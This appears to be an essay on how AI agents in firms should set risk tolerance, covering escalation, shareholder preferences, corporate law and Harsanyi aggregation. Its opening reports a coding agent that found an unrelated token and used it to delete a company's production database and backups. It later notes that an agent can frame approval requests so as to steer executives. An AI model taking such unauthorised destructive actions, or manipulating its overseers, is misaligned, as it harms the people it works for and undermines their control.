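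Limits on an agent's authority are reliable only if its technical permissions match them. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that provides software to car rental businesses. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The founder, Jeremy Crane, was still restoring service 30 hours later. No reasonable agent could have believed that Crane wanted this, so under the Restatement of Agency's test the coding agent had no authority to delete the data, but the API accepted the token.

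### Turning a risk appetite statement into rules

Many boards already record how much risk they will accept in a risk appetite statement, a document that covers each kind of risk the firm faces. A typical sentence might read: "We have a low appetite for service outages and a moderate appetite for product investment." Executives can discuss a sentence like that, but an agent deciding whether to release an update at midnight can't do much with it. For the payments firm, someone would have to translate it into rules such as these:

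- **Limit per action:** never release an update with more than a 5% chance of an outage.
- **Total risk budget:** keep the expected outage losses from all of a month's releases below $2m.
- **Approval threshold:** get a person's approval for any release that could lose more than $0.5m.
- **Risk tolerance:** use $20m to choose among the options that the other rules allow.

The budget is necessary because small risks add up. A hundred independent updates, each with a 4% chance of causing an outage, would all pass the first rule, but together they have a 98% chance of causing at least one. A budget also removes the incentive to split one large release into several that each fall under the limit.

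Software can enforce rules like the first three. Pasupuleti, Allala and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Policy-Compliant Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI*, propose a system called CAMCO, which sits between a firm's AI agents and the actions they want to take. It looks for the combination of actions that solves this problem:

maximise Σ Uᵢ(s, aᵢ)

subject to Φ(a) = 1, Σ Rᵢ(aᵢ) ≤ τ, and aᵢ ∈ Fᵢ(s) for every agent i

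Here aᵢ is the action of agent i, s is the current state of the business, and Uᵢ measures how useful the action is. Φ equals 1 if the actions together comply with every company policy, such as a rule that nobody may approve their own payment. Rᵢ is the action's risk score, a weighted sum of financial, compliance, operational and reputational risk. τ is the most risk the agents may take in total. Fᵢ(s) is the set of actions that agent i has the permission and resources to take.

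Each agent proposes an action, and CAMCO replaces any proposal that breaks a policy with the nearest one that complies. If total risk is still above the ceiling τ, CAMCO applies a penalty weight λ (lambda) to risk, so that each agent now maximises Uᵢ − λRᵢ, and raises λ until total risk falls below τ. If that fails after a set number of rounds, the agents return to a safe configuration and a person reviews the case.

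Suppose three agents at the payments firm each have an update like tonight's ready to release. Each release is worth $1m on average, and waiting is worth $0.4m. If the risk score is the expected outage loss, each release scores $0.8m, and the total of $2.4m exceeds a budget of $2m. Once λ passes 0.75, releasing is worth less than waiting. Because the three agents are identical and use the same λ, they all switch to waiting at once, although two of the releases would have fitted within the budget. A firm with many similar agents would need some way to break such ties.

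Pasupuleti and colleagues tested CAMCO in simulations of payment approvals, payroll changes and cloud software deployment, running each 500 times. It never broke a policy, and it kept 92% to 97% of the usefulness that unconstrained agents achieved. Unconstrained agents broke policies in 19% to 31% of their joint actions. A system that only checked fixed rules also broke no policies, but it kept 66% to 75% of the usefulness and often reached no decision. In the deployment simulation, the closest to the payments firm's situation, the fixed-rule system reached no decision 19% of the time, compared with 2% for CAMCO. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulations in which the software knew every action's risk score.

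The CAMCO paper describes τ and the weights as settings that the enterprise configures, but it does not discuss who in the enterprise should choose them or how, which is the question that divides the founder and the fund. The choice matters because the share of usefulness kept fell from 99% at the loosest ceiling that Pasupuleti and colleagues tried to 78% at the tightest.

The formulation also has a risk limit but no risk tolerance. If λ starts at zero, risk carries no penalty until the total reaches τ, so an agent with enough room under that limit will take a large gamble for a tiny gain. A firm could fix this by starting λ above zero, but someone would still have to choose the starting value. CAMCO also makes two assumptions that are doubtful for the payments firm. It adds up risks as if they were separate, which Pasupuleti and colleagues acknowledge may understate the danger when they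 are closely linked, as when several updates depend on the same database. The argument that the agents will eventually settle also assumes that every agent has a safe default with zero risk, which the banks that hurried out security updates in November 2026 did not have.

### When authority is silent or contradictory

The authority view's weakest point is that it requires somebody to have made a decision. The firm may never have set a risk tolerance, it may have set one too vague to apply, or two departments may have set different ones. An agent told to follow the authorised decision-maker then cannot tell whom to follow.

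Surveys suggest that this is common. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives for IBM between September 14 and 24, 2026, at organizations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports that 98% had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. When asked who was responsible for bad outcomes from AI agents, only 17% of respondents gave the most common answer, the chief information officer or chief technology officer.

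The 17% figure is weaker evidence of confusion than it may appear, because the survey could have produced the same result if every company had clearly assigned the job, but to different roles. IBM's *Where AI breaks or breaks through*, a separate study of 1,000 senior executives, provides more direct evidence. Seven in ten reported unclear decision rights, unclear accountability and governance that couldn't keep up. IBM sells software for governing AI, so it has an interest in such findings, and both surveys rely on what executives say about their own companies.

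In the Censuswide survey, 56% of the executives also said that when their company wants to deploy AI faster than its governance is ready for, it goes ahead within agreed risk limits, while 33% said it delays. Only 37% had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance. If both figures cover all the respondents, at least 19% work at companies that rely on agreed limits without such an estimate. Some of those limits may still be clear, but the boards have not compared them with a formal estimate of the financial risk.

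Defenders of the authority view reply that an agent with unclear instructions should escalate the decision, meaning pass it to someone with the authority to make it. This lets the agent respect the firm's procedure even before the procedure has produced an answer, because asking prompts somebody to decide. Escalation also has an end point, because a dispute that managers can't settle goes to the executives and then to the board, which can vote. In the Censuswide survey, 32% of executives expected to need defined thresholds for escalation by 2027, and three-quarters expected AI agents to have some autonomy over decisions by then.

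### What asking is worth

Asking takes time, so the agent needs to know when asking is worthwhile. Suppose the payments firm's agent doesn't know the firm's risk tolerance, but estimates from past documents that there is a 70% chance it is $20m and a 30% chance it is $5m. The agent can release the update, wait, or ask the chief executive which figure applies.

| | Tolerance is $20m (70% likely) | Tolerance is $5m (30% likely) | Average |
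|---|---|---|---|
| Release without asking | $0.74m | −$0.47m | $0.38m |
| Wait without asking | $0.40m | $0.40m | $0.40m |
| Ask, then follow the answer | $0.74m | $0.40m | $0.64m |

If the agent can't ask, it should wait, even though the firm would probably want the release. Releasing against a cautious firm's wishes costs $0.87m, while waiting against a bold firm's wishes costs only $0.34m, so waiting is better by about $0.02m. If the agent can ask, the average rises from $0.40m to $0.64m, so asking is worth up to about $0.24m.

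Averaging certainty equivalents in this way is a simplification. It makes the agent risk neutral about which policy the firm has, and it treats a dollar of value to a cautious firm as equal to a dollar of value to a bold one. An agent more worried about defying a cautious principal would need to be more confident before releasing without asking. The figure also assumes that the answer is correct and costs nothing to get.

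Asking is worth less as the agent becomes more certain. If it were 90% sure that the tolerance was $20m, releasing would be better than waiting, and asking would be worth about $90,000. At 99%, asking would be worth less than $9,000, and even a short delay could cost more than that.

The value of escalation also depends on the size of the stakes. If an update had the same odds but half the gains and losses, a firm with either tolerance would prefer to release it, so asking which tolerance applies would not change what the agent did. Escalation is therefore most useful when the plausible tolerances lead to different choices. A fixed dollar threshold identifies these cases only roughly. Under such a threshold, the agent would have to ask the chief executive about an update with a 3% chance of an $8m outage, which even the founder would release. Firms still have reason to keep a dollar threshold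 as a backstop, because the agent's probabilities may be wrong and the threshold does not depend on them.

Consulting people can delay action. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,667 senior executives in which 75% reported delays to AI-driven action because of governance, risk or compliance. Requests for approval presumably caused only some of these delays, and some of the delays may have prevented losses. The agent also needs a rule for when nobody replies. Waiting is a sensible default for tonight's update, but a firm with an open security hole might prefer that the agent proceed, and it should decide this in advance.

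### Asking the question fairly

An agent that decides what an executive sees can influence the executive's decision while appearing to defer. Under the Restatement, an agent that wants the principal's consent to an otherwise disloyal act must disclose every fact it knows, or should know, that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The rule covers conflicts of interest, but its disclosure standard suits any request for approval.

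For tonight's update, the relevant facts include the regulator's 5% limit, the harms not counted in the $8m, and how uncertain the 10% estimate is. That uncertainty could decide the matter, since a firm with a tolerance of $20m would release at a 10% chance of an outage but wait at 13%. The agent should also report that the employees object and that the fund would prefer to release. On the authority view, other stakeholders' wishes properly influence a decision when the agent passes them on and the person in charge weighs them.

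Under the Restatement, a principal may tell the agent that there are certain facts the principal doesn't wish to know, as an executive who wants shorter messages might. This would be unwise for directors, because the business judgment rule protects them only if they used the important information reasonably available to them.

An agent can report all the facts and still present them in a way that favours one option. It could describe the choice as a sure gain of $0.4m against a gamble that might lose $8m. Or it could start from the $2m that a successful release would bring, so that waiting becomes a certain loss of $1.6m, while releasing has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing $10m. The outcomes are identical, but the experienced executives in the studies that Wehrung reviewed often preferred a gamble to a certain loss, so the second description would probably get more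 releases approved. An agent can reduce this effect by showing the final outcomes in a standard format and keeping its own recommendation separate.

The wording of the question also matters, because an agent that asks the founder "How much risk would you accept?" may get the founder's personal figure of $5m. Spetzler avoided this at Gamma by asking executives what they would recommend as company policy. The firm's schedule of approval limits should determine who receives each request. If the agent could pick between a cautious finance chief and a bold head of product, it would in effect be choosing the answer.

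A more ordinary danger is approval fatigue, where a manager who receives hundreds of requests a day starts approving them out of habit. If the chief executive in the example approved every release regardless of the firm's tolerance, asking would produce the same result as releasing without asking, an average of $0.38m, slightly worse than waiting. If the chief executive approved half of the releases that a $5m tolerance should rule out, the value of asking would fall from $0.24m to about $0.11m. The firm's records would still show that a person had approved each of these releases.

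The best remedy is to ask fewer and broader questions. If the agent asks an executive whether the firm's tolerance is above or below $9.8m, rather than whether to approve tonight's update, the answer settles tonight's case and every later update with the same odds and payoffs. Asking the first time is then worth far more than $0.24m, enough to justify a proper discussion, perhaps by the board. The agent can apply the answer as a standing rule until a set date, or until circumstances change enough that whoever gave it might no longer agree.

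## The view that the agent should use the shareholders' risk tolerance

Under the authority view, if the payments firm's board has set no risk policy, the founder decides as chief executive, using a tolerance of $5m. That figure reflects how much of the founder's own wealth is in the firm, yet most of the money at risk belongs to other people. The shareholder view starts from this objection. It holds that managers work for the owners, so managers and any AI agent they use as a tool should take the risks the owners want.

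The argument rests on the duty of loyalty, which requires directors and officers to put the owners' interests ahead of their own. Employees and lenders have contracts that specify what the firm owes them, while shareholders get whatever is left after the firm has paid everyone else. In a passage Smith quotes, the legal scholars Easterbrook and Fischel write that shareholders "receive few explicit promises" and instead have a vote and the managers' duties of loyalty and care. Smith concludes that a manager whose savings and career depend on the firm should ignore that when choosing risks for it.

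On this view, the directors should give the agent the shareholders' risk tolerance, and the agent should assume that tolerance if the directors have given it none. This does not give the pension fund authority over the agent.

### From an owner's tolerance to the firm's

In Smith's model, each shareholder owns a fixed fraction s of the firm and receives that fraction of whatever a gamble pays after wages, taxes and debts. The shareholders are risk averse and agree on the probabilities. The firm's gambles are independent of everything else that affects the shareholders' wealth.

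If the firm makes x, a shareholder with an exponential utility curve and a personal risk tolerance of ρ gets utility −exp(−sx/ρ). A firm with a risk tolerance of ρ/s would have exactly the same curve, so that is the tolerance this shareholder would like the firm to use:

target risk tolerance = ρ / s

The founder owns 20% of the payments firm and has a personal tolerance of $1m, which gives a target of $5m for the firm. The pension fund owns 0.01% and has a tolerance of $100,000, which gives a target of $1bn. The fund's own tolerance is a tenth of the founder's, but its target for the firm is 200 times as high. The fund would gain $200 or lose $800 from tonight's release, while the founder would gain $400,000 or lose $1.6m.

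The firm still needs one policy for both of them. Smith requires three things of it:

- The firm must be able to rank any two gambles. A rule that required every shareholder's consent would fail this test, because it would leave many choices undecided.
- If some shareholders prefer one gamble to another and none has the opposite preference, the firm must prefer it too. If all of them are indifferent, so is the firm.
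- Small changes to a gamble must change the firm's valuation only slightly.

He does not assume that the firm follows expected utility theory. His Proposition 1 shows that these conditions are enough to put the firm's risk tolerance between the lowest and the highest of its shareholders' targets:

min(ρ₁/s₁, …, ρₙ/sₙ) ≤ firm's risk tolerance ≤ max(ρ₁/s₁, …, ρₙ/sₙ)

The same bounds apply to certainty equivalents. Suppose no shareholder wants the firm to value the release at more than $1m. Then every shareholder would prefer their share of any sure sum above $1m to their share of the release, so the firm must prefer the sure sum too and cannot value the release at more than $1m. The lower bound follows in the same way. For risk tolerances, Smith shows that a firm bolder than all its shareholders would sometimes choose a gamble when they all preferred the alternative.

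The three conditions allow the firm to give almost all the weight to one shareholder, so the bounds cannot be tighter without further assumptions. If the founder and the fund have the lowest and highest targets, the payments firm may use any tolerance from $5m to $1bn, and so may value the release at anything from −$0.47m to almost $1m. Waiting is worth $0.4m, which is within that range, so a manager who is loyal in Smith's sense may either release or wait. Loyalty would settle the choice only if the chance of an outage were below about 5.9% or above about 15.9%, where the founder and the fund agree.

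### How much risk diversified owners want

Smith gets a more definite answer for large companies, because most of their shareholders want the company to use a risk tolerance far above any that executives report. In his example, a shareholder with a personal risk tolerance of $100,000 has $10,000 invested in a company worth $10bn. The shareholder owns a millionth of the company and would like it to act with a tolerance of $100bn, ten times its value.

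The company's size drops out of the calculation. If p is the shareholder's risk tolerance as a fraction of their wealth, and f is the fraction of their wealth invested in the firm, then

target risk tolerance / value of the firm = p / f

Smith cites a 1997 survey of people aged 51 to 61 that found a median p of about 1/7. A tenth of them had a p of 1/25 or below, and another tenth had one above about 1/2. The table shows the target, as a multiple of the firm's value, for investors whose p spans roughly that range.

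| Share of wealth in the firm | Bold investor (p = 1/2) | Fairly typical investor (p = 1/6) | Cautious investor (p = 1/25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 17 | 4 |
| 5% | 10 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 2 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Smith concludes that if shareholders have no more than 5% of their wealth in a company, the company's risk tolerance should be at least as large as its value. That is at least five times the tolerance under McNamee and Celona's rule, which sets it at 20% of the company's value. By Smith's standard, ExxonMobil's tolerance in 2005 would have been at least $350bn. With that tolerance, the company would give up less than $0.4m of average gain to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $500m.

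An AI agent at such a company could choose by expected value in nearly every case. Howard had found that attitudes to risk mattered in only 5% to 10% of business decision analyses, even assuming much lower risk tolerances. For the few decisions with very large stakes, Smith suggests consulting shareholders and perhaps holding a vote.

The advice depends on what the payoffs include. Smith assumes they already cover the costs of financial distress, such as a damaged reputation or the departure of key staff. If the payments firm's $8m covers only refunds and repairs, an agent using a $1bn tolerance would release too often. The remedy would be to add the missing costs to the $8m rather than lower the tolerance.

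The assumption that firms' failures are independent is more serious for AI agents. The pension fund can tolerate an outage at one firm because its other investments are unaffected. But many firms' agents may run on the same model and make the same mistake in the same week, causing outages as widespread as those of November 2026. The fund would then lose money on many holdings at once, and its small stake in each would not protect it. The $1bn figure is reasonable for a fault that only the payments firm could have, but too high for one that the fund's other holdings would share.

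### When shareholders agree

The founder and the fund disagree because the founder owns so much of the firm. Smith shows that if investors could trade their shares freely and cared only about risk and return, each would end up with a stake proportional to their risk tolerance. For small gambles, they would then all want the firm to have the same risk tolerance, equal to the sum of their own. If their utility curves are exponential, this holds for large gambles too.

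Suppose the risk tolerances of all the payments firm's shareholders add up to $1bn. The fund's tolerance is 0.01% of that total and it owns 0.01% of the firm, so its stake already matches its tolerance. The founder should own 0.1% instead of 20%, and with that stake would also want the firm to use a risk tolerance of $1bn. But founders keep large stakes for other reasons, such as control, and outside investors may want them to, as an incentive.

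Insurance could bring the two together without any sale of shares. An outage would leave the founder $2m worse off than a successful release. If the founder bought $2m of cover at its average cost of $0.2m, releasing would give the founder a certain $0.2m, compared with $80,000 from waiting. The founder would want the release at any premium below $0.32m. Economists call markets complete when people can hedge every uncertainty in this way. In complete markets, a gamble's market value equals its properly calculated certainty equivalent, and shareholders can disagree about risk in their private lives while agreeing about what the firm should do. In practice, an insurer would hesitate to sell this cover to the person who decides when the software is ready.

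Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, note that even with complete markets, shareholder unanimity requires the firm to have no power over prices or wages. Even if profits suffer, a General Motors shareholder who buys its cars may want lower prices, and one who works there may want higher pay. At the payments firm, an engineer who owns shares could reasonably prefer to wait, although someone who only owned shares would favor releasing.

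### Why the share price can mislead

A manager who cannot survey the shareholders might instead try to maximize the firm's market value, as finance textbooks commonly recommend. Smith found that this can lead a firm to choose an option that every shareholder thinks is worse than an alternative.

In his example, three investors own a firm and can trade its shares with each other. The firm can take either a sure $2m or an even chance of $5m or nothing. After trading, all three want the firm to value the gamble at about $2.15m, so they all prefer it to the sure sum. But at the price their shares trade for, the whole gamble is worth only $1.80m, so a manager who maximised market value would take the $2m.

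The market price is lower than the shareholders' own valuation because it measures what investors would pay for slightly more of the gamble, and each additional portion is worth less to them than the last. For a small gamble with mean μ and variance σ², an investor with risk tolerance ρ values a fraction s at about sμ − s²σ²/2ρ. The deduction for risk grows with the square of s, so the deduction per unit of stake is twice as large at the margin as it is on average. The market price therefore deducts twice as much for risk as the shareholders themselves would.

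At a payments firm whose owners had a combined risk tolerance of $1bn, the extra deduction for tonight's release would be about $4,500, too little to matter. If a few people owned the firm and their combined tolerance were $12m, they would all value the release at $0.53m and prefer it to waiting, but the release's market price would be slightly below zero. An agent that used the share price to infer what the owners want would make its biggest mistakes at small, closely held firms, where it is also easiest to ask the owners directly.

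### Who wins a vote

Share price does not help if nobody trades anything resembling the risk in question. DeMarzo (1993), in *Majority Voting and Corporate Control*, shows that when markets are incomplete, the goal of maximising a firm's value does not determine a single plan. He therefore considers what happens if shareholders vote. If there is a plan that no majority of the shares would vote to replace, it is generally the one that is best for the largest shareholder.

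The founder, with 20% of the votes, would get their way if no one else at the payments firm owned as much. This result concerns plans with many parts, where opponents of the founder's plan each want to change something different and may not form a stable majority for any one alternative. But if diversified investors owned the other 80%, they could outvote the founder on a single yes-or-no question, such as whether to release at a 10% chance of an outage.

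The board usually decides which questions go to a vote, and DeMarzo also considers a version of the model in which the board controls the agenda. In that version, shareholders who are not on the board have no influence on the outcome. A firm that says its agent uses "the shareholders' risk tolerance" may therefore be using the risk tolerance of one or two directors with large holdings. The firm could avoid this by publishing the figure it uses and how it arrived at it.

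### Shareholders who care about more than money

Smith's shareholders care only about what the firm pays them. Hart and Zingales argue that real shareholders also have ethical concerns, and that a company should serve their welfare rather than its own market value. They are responding to Milton Friedman, who argued in a 1970 article that executives should run a business as its owners wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Friedman thought that owners who cared about a good cause could donate their profits to it. Hart and Zingales agree when making money and doing good are separable, as with corporate gifts to charity. They disagree when the firm makes its money by causing harm, because shareholders often cannot undo it afterwards at reasonable cost. They give the example of Walmart selling the high-capacity magazines used in mass killings.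 Stopping the sales may do more good than giving shareholders the profits to spend on gun control.

In their model, a firm chooses between a clean action and a dirty one, which earns more but does damage d to outsiders. A shareholder who gives that damage a weight λ between 0 and 1 votes for the clean action if

π(clean) > π(dirty) − λd

where π is profit. Suppose an outage at the payments firm would cost the retailers that use it $10m on top of the firm's own $8m. At a 10% chance, that is $1m of damage on average. The model has no uncertainty in it, but a risk-neutral shareholder could apply it to the averages. Waiting earns $0.4m and releasing earns $1m, so the shareholder would vote to wait if λ were above 0.6. An agent that knew only this shareholder's risk tolerance would release the update against their wishes.

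The agent couldn't infer λ from share prices either. Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in, so someone who would vote for the clean action may still pay full price for shares in a dirty company. They recommend that shareholders vote on company policy. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* adds that a vote addresses Friedman's worry about managers who pursue their own causes with other people's money, since shareholders who care only about profit can reject the proposal.

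Shareholders can't vote on every software update, but an annual vote on a few policies would be practical. The payments firm could ask its shareholders how much of its customers' losses the agent should count as the firm's own. The answer would be more useful than another estimate of their risk tolerance, because for a firm with diversified owners the choice depends much more on λ than on whether ρ is $500m or $1bn.

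### To whom directors owe loyalty

Delaware courts say that directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. In 2022 a shareholder in Meta, James McRitchie, sued its directors and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, on the theory that "stockholders" must mean diversified investors. Institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares. McRitchie argued that diversified investors do well when the whole economy does well, so Meta's directors should not raise its profits in ways that harmed other companies or the public.

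In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the judge, Laster (2024), dismissed the claim. He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company, an assumption underlying numerous Delaware Supreme Court decisions. A company that wants its directors to serve diversified investors can say so in its charter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) describes the result as unsurprising but raises the concern that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on directors' freedom to reduce such harms.

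Suppose the pension fund also owns 0.01% of the affected retailers, along with its 0.01% of the payments firm. An outage would then cost the fund its share of $18m instead of $8m. The average gain from releasing would be 0.9 × $2m − 0.1 × $18m, which is zero, so the fund would want the agent to wait. Diversification makes the fund more willing to risk losses confined to the payments firm, but more cautious about losses that spread to its other holdings. Under *McRitchie*, the directors have no duty to consider those other holdings.

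The case was about harm to the rest of the economy, so it does not stop a Delaware board from adopting Smith's high tolerances. But the business judgment rule equally protects a cautious board. So under Delaware law, the shareholder view is more a goal that a loyal director might adopt than a duty that anyone could enforce.

Other legal systems give shareholders a less exclusive claim. Section 172 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 tells directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. In doing so, they must consider the long term, employees, customers, suppliers, the community, the environment and the need to treat shareholders fairly relative to one another. A British payments firm's directors could still choose $1bn, but they should first consider the engineers' jobs and the founder's exposure. More than 30 US states have "constituency statutes", most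 of which allow but do not require directors to consider employees, customers and others. Delaware has no such statute for ordinary corporations.

The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people whom the company materially affects and against a public benefit named in its charter. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to illustrate how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Musk, Gadinis said, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. A public benefit corporation's directors could have weighed other considerations. An agent at such a company cannot rely on the shareholders'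 risk tolerance alone, because the shareholders' financial interests are only one of the things its directors must balance, and the law does not specify how much weight each should get.

Delaware has also changed its rules for powerful shareholders. A controlling shareholder owes duties to the others, and a court had treated Musk as Tesla's controlling shareholder although he held only 22% of the voting stock. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shareholder Voting Power*, legislators responded with a rule that a stake below one-third cannot make someone a controlling shareholder on its own. American courts had long avoided such thresholds, and CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) describes Supreme Court decisions of 1937 and 1939 that refused to rule out control below one-third. The payments firm's founder, with 20%, can now vote for a cautious policy with less fear that a court will impose a controller's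 duties, though the founder still owes duties as an executive. Another amendment reversed a court decision against agreements that shift control from the board to a shareholder. A founder may therefore be able to use a contract to gain a say over risk that their shares alone would not give them.

### Votes and money at Anthropic

Smith's formula assumes that the people who own a firm's profits are the ones whose wishes count. At Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, votes and profits belong largely to different people. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, describes five kinds of common stock.

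| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the directors who make up a majority of the board | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
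| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Each of the seven co-founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies that the seven together own roughly 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the profits but still a majority of the general votes. The gap between equity and control is smaller at Meta, where Zuckerberg has majority control with 13.6% of the equity.

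A co-founder who owns about 1.4% of Anthropic would want the company's risk tolerance to be about 70 times their own. If they gave away 80% of their shares and their own tolerance stayed the same, this target would rise fivefold. If their own tolerance fell in proportion to their shareholding, as it might for someone whose wealth is nearly all in Anthropic, the target would not change. It is therefore unclear from the pledge whether the founders will want the company to take more financial risk.

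The formula cannot be applied to the trust, because it divides risk tolerance by share of the profits and the trustees' share is zero. Anthropic intended them to have no share, since it wanted "financially disinterested" trustees who would protect its mission of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Their attitude to risk has to come from how they interpret that mission. They might be indifferent to a large financial loss and very worried about a small chance of serious harm to the public.

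The trust's power has limits, however. Ortutay reports that it elects three of the seven directors and that other shareholders, among whom the founders have the majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent. Gadinis said the trust cannot make everyday decisions for the directors and may be unable to remove a majority of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

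CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that public investors provided a record $81.3bn in the November offering. The filing warned them that they generally could not affect the outcome of any vote. However, if most of the co-founders cannot agree how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The outside investors could then decide a question of risk that divided the founders.

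Economists disagree with founders about the merits of unequal voting rights. Harris and Raviv (1988), in *Corporate Governance*, derived conditions under which one vote per share is best for society. They also showed that an entrepreneur would, if allowed, issue one security with all the votes and another with all the profits, which is close to what Anthropic did. But public investors have not obviously suffered from unequal votes. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because founders of the most promising companies are better placed to insist on control. Neither result tests Anthropic's justification that the structure protects people who own no shares.

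An agent at Anthropic told to use "the shareholders' risk tolerance" could justify following the public investors, the founders or the trust. The instruction is much clearer at a company where the people with most of the votes also have most of the money at stake.

### Losses that contracts leave out

Critics say the shareholder view lets owners gamble with other people's livelihoods. If the payments firm's agent releases a hundred updates like tonight's, shareholders gain $60m on average compared with waiting. Suppose each outage gives an engineer a 5% chance of losing their job, which would cost them $100,000. Over the hundred updates, the engineer has about a 39% chance of losing the job, for an average loss of $39,000. Creditors of a firm close to insolvency are similarly exposed.

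Defenders reply that employees and creditors agreed to their terms. This is the contractarian view of the firm, which treats it as a network of contracts among people who each look after their own interests. An engineer can ask for higher pay or a severance package, and a lender can charge more interest or restrict what the firm does. Smith's model already deducts what the firm owes under those contracts before it calculates a gamble's value to shareholders. In the example, fifty engineers in this position would together lose about $2m on average, so the firm could also compensate them fully and still leave its shareholders about $58m ahead.

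The reply works only if the contracts anticipated the risk. Hart and Zingales mention a large literature on firms with incomplete contracts, where workers, customers and creditors are vulnerable once they have committed themselves. An engineer may have accepted a salary when the founder approved every release and almost never took a 10% chance of an outage. If the board then raises the agent's risk tolerance from $5m to $1bn, the engineer immediately becomes more likely to lose the job, but the salary stays the same. The engineer can ask for more at the next pay review but may not get it. Lenders are usually better protected, and UK law also requires directors to consider creditors' interests when insolvency is near.

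AI agents could make the contractarian reply stronger. A human manager's attitude to risk is hard to describe in a contract and harder to verify, but an agent's risk tolerance can be a number in a settings file. A lender could make a loan conditional on the firm keeping that number below a stated level, and a union could bargain for severance pay that rises whenever the firm raises the number. Both arrangements would require the firm to disclose the setting and let someone check that the agent uses it, and shareholders who benefit from keeping the setting secret have little reason to offer either.

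## The view that the agent should combine everyone's risk attitudes

The third answer is that the agent should act on a compromise between the risk attitudes of everyone its decision affects, including people whom contracts don't fully protect. Contracts protect the payments firm's engineers only against risks that somebody foresaw, and a person whose rent payment fails in an outage may have no contract with the firm at all.

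The case for a compromise starts with the risk that tonight's release poses to all of these people. If an engineer could lose their job over an outage, their unwillingness to take that risk is a reason to wait, even if they own no shares and have no say in choosing the board. The pension fund's willingness to risk an outage is likewise a reason to release.

A compromise should also satisfy the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires the group to choose a risky option if everyone prefers it before anyone knows the outcome. For example, if the founder, the fund, the engineers and the customers would all prefer to release, the agent should release, because waiting would benefit none of them. Combined with expected utility theory, this principle determines almost the whole form of the compromise, even though it applies only when people already agree.

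### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved this result, now called the aggregation theorem, in a paper on the foundations of utilitarianism, Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it with three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences among gambles follow expected utility theory.
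- The group's preferences among gambles follow it too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group. If at least one person prefers an option and nobody prefers the alternative, the group prefers it too.

The group's utility W must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

where every weight aᵢ is positive and b is a constant that affects no choice. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, and it can break down if people disagree about them.

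*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof for two people that uses almost no mathematics. Suppose the two people are an owner and an engineer, and each person's worst outcome has utility 0 and their best has utility 1. An outcome has utility 0.7 for someone who values it exactly as much as a 70% chance of their best outcome and a 30% chance of their worst. The pair (p, q) stands for an outcome with utility p for the owner and q for the engineer. On the group's own scale, (0, 0) has utility 0, (1, 1) has utility 1, (1, 0) has utility w, and (0, 1) has utility v.

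1. The owner is indifferent between an outcome of utility p and a gamble with probability p of their best outcome. If the engineer gets their worst outcome either way, both people are indifferent between (p, 0) and a gamble that yields (1, 0) with probability p and (0, 0) otherwise. The group must be indifferent too, so (p, 0) is worth wp to it. By the same reasoning, (0, q) is worth vq.
2. Now compare two coin tosses. One yields (p, q) or (0, 0), and the other yields (p, 0) or (0, q). In both, the owner has an even chance of p or 0 and the engineer has an even chance of q or 0. Both people are indifferent between the tosses, so the group is as well.
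3. The toss between (p, q) and (0, 0) is worth half of W(p, q) to the group. The other toss is worth half of wp + vq. Therefore W(p, q) = wp + vq, which is a weighted sum.

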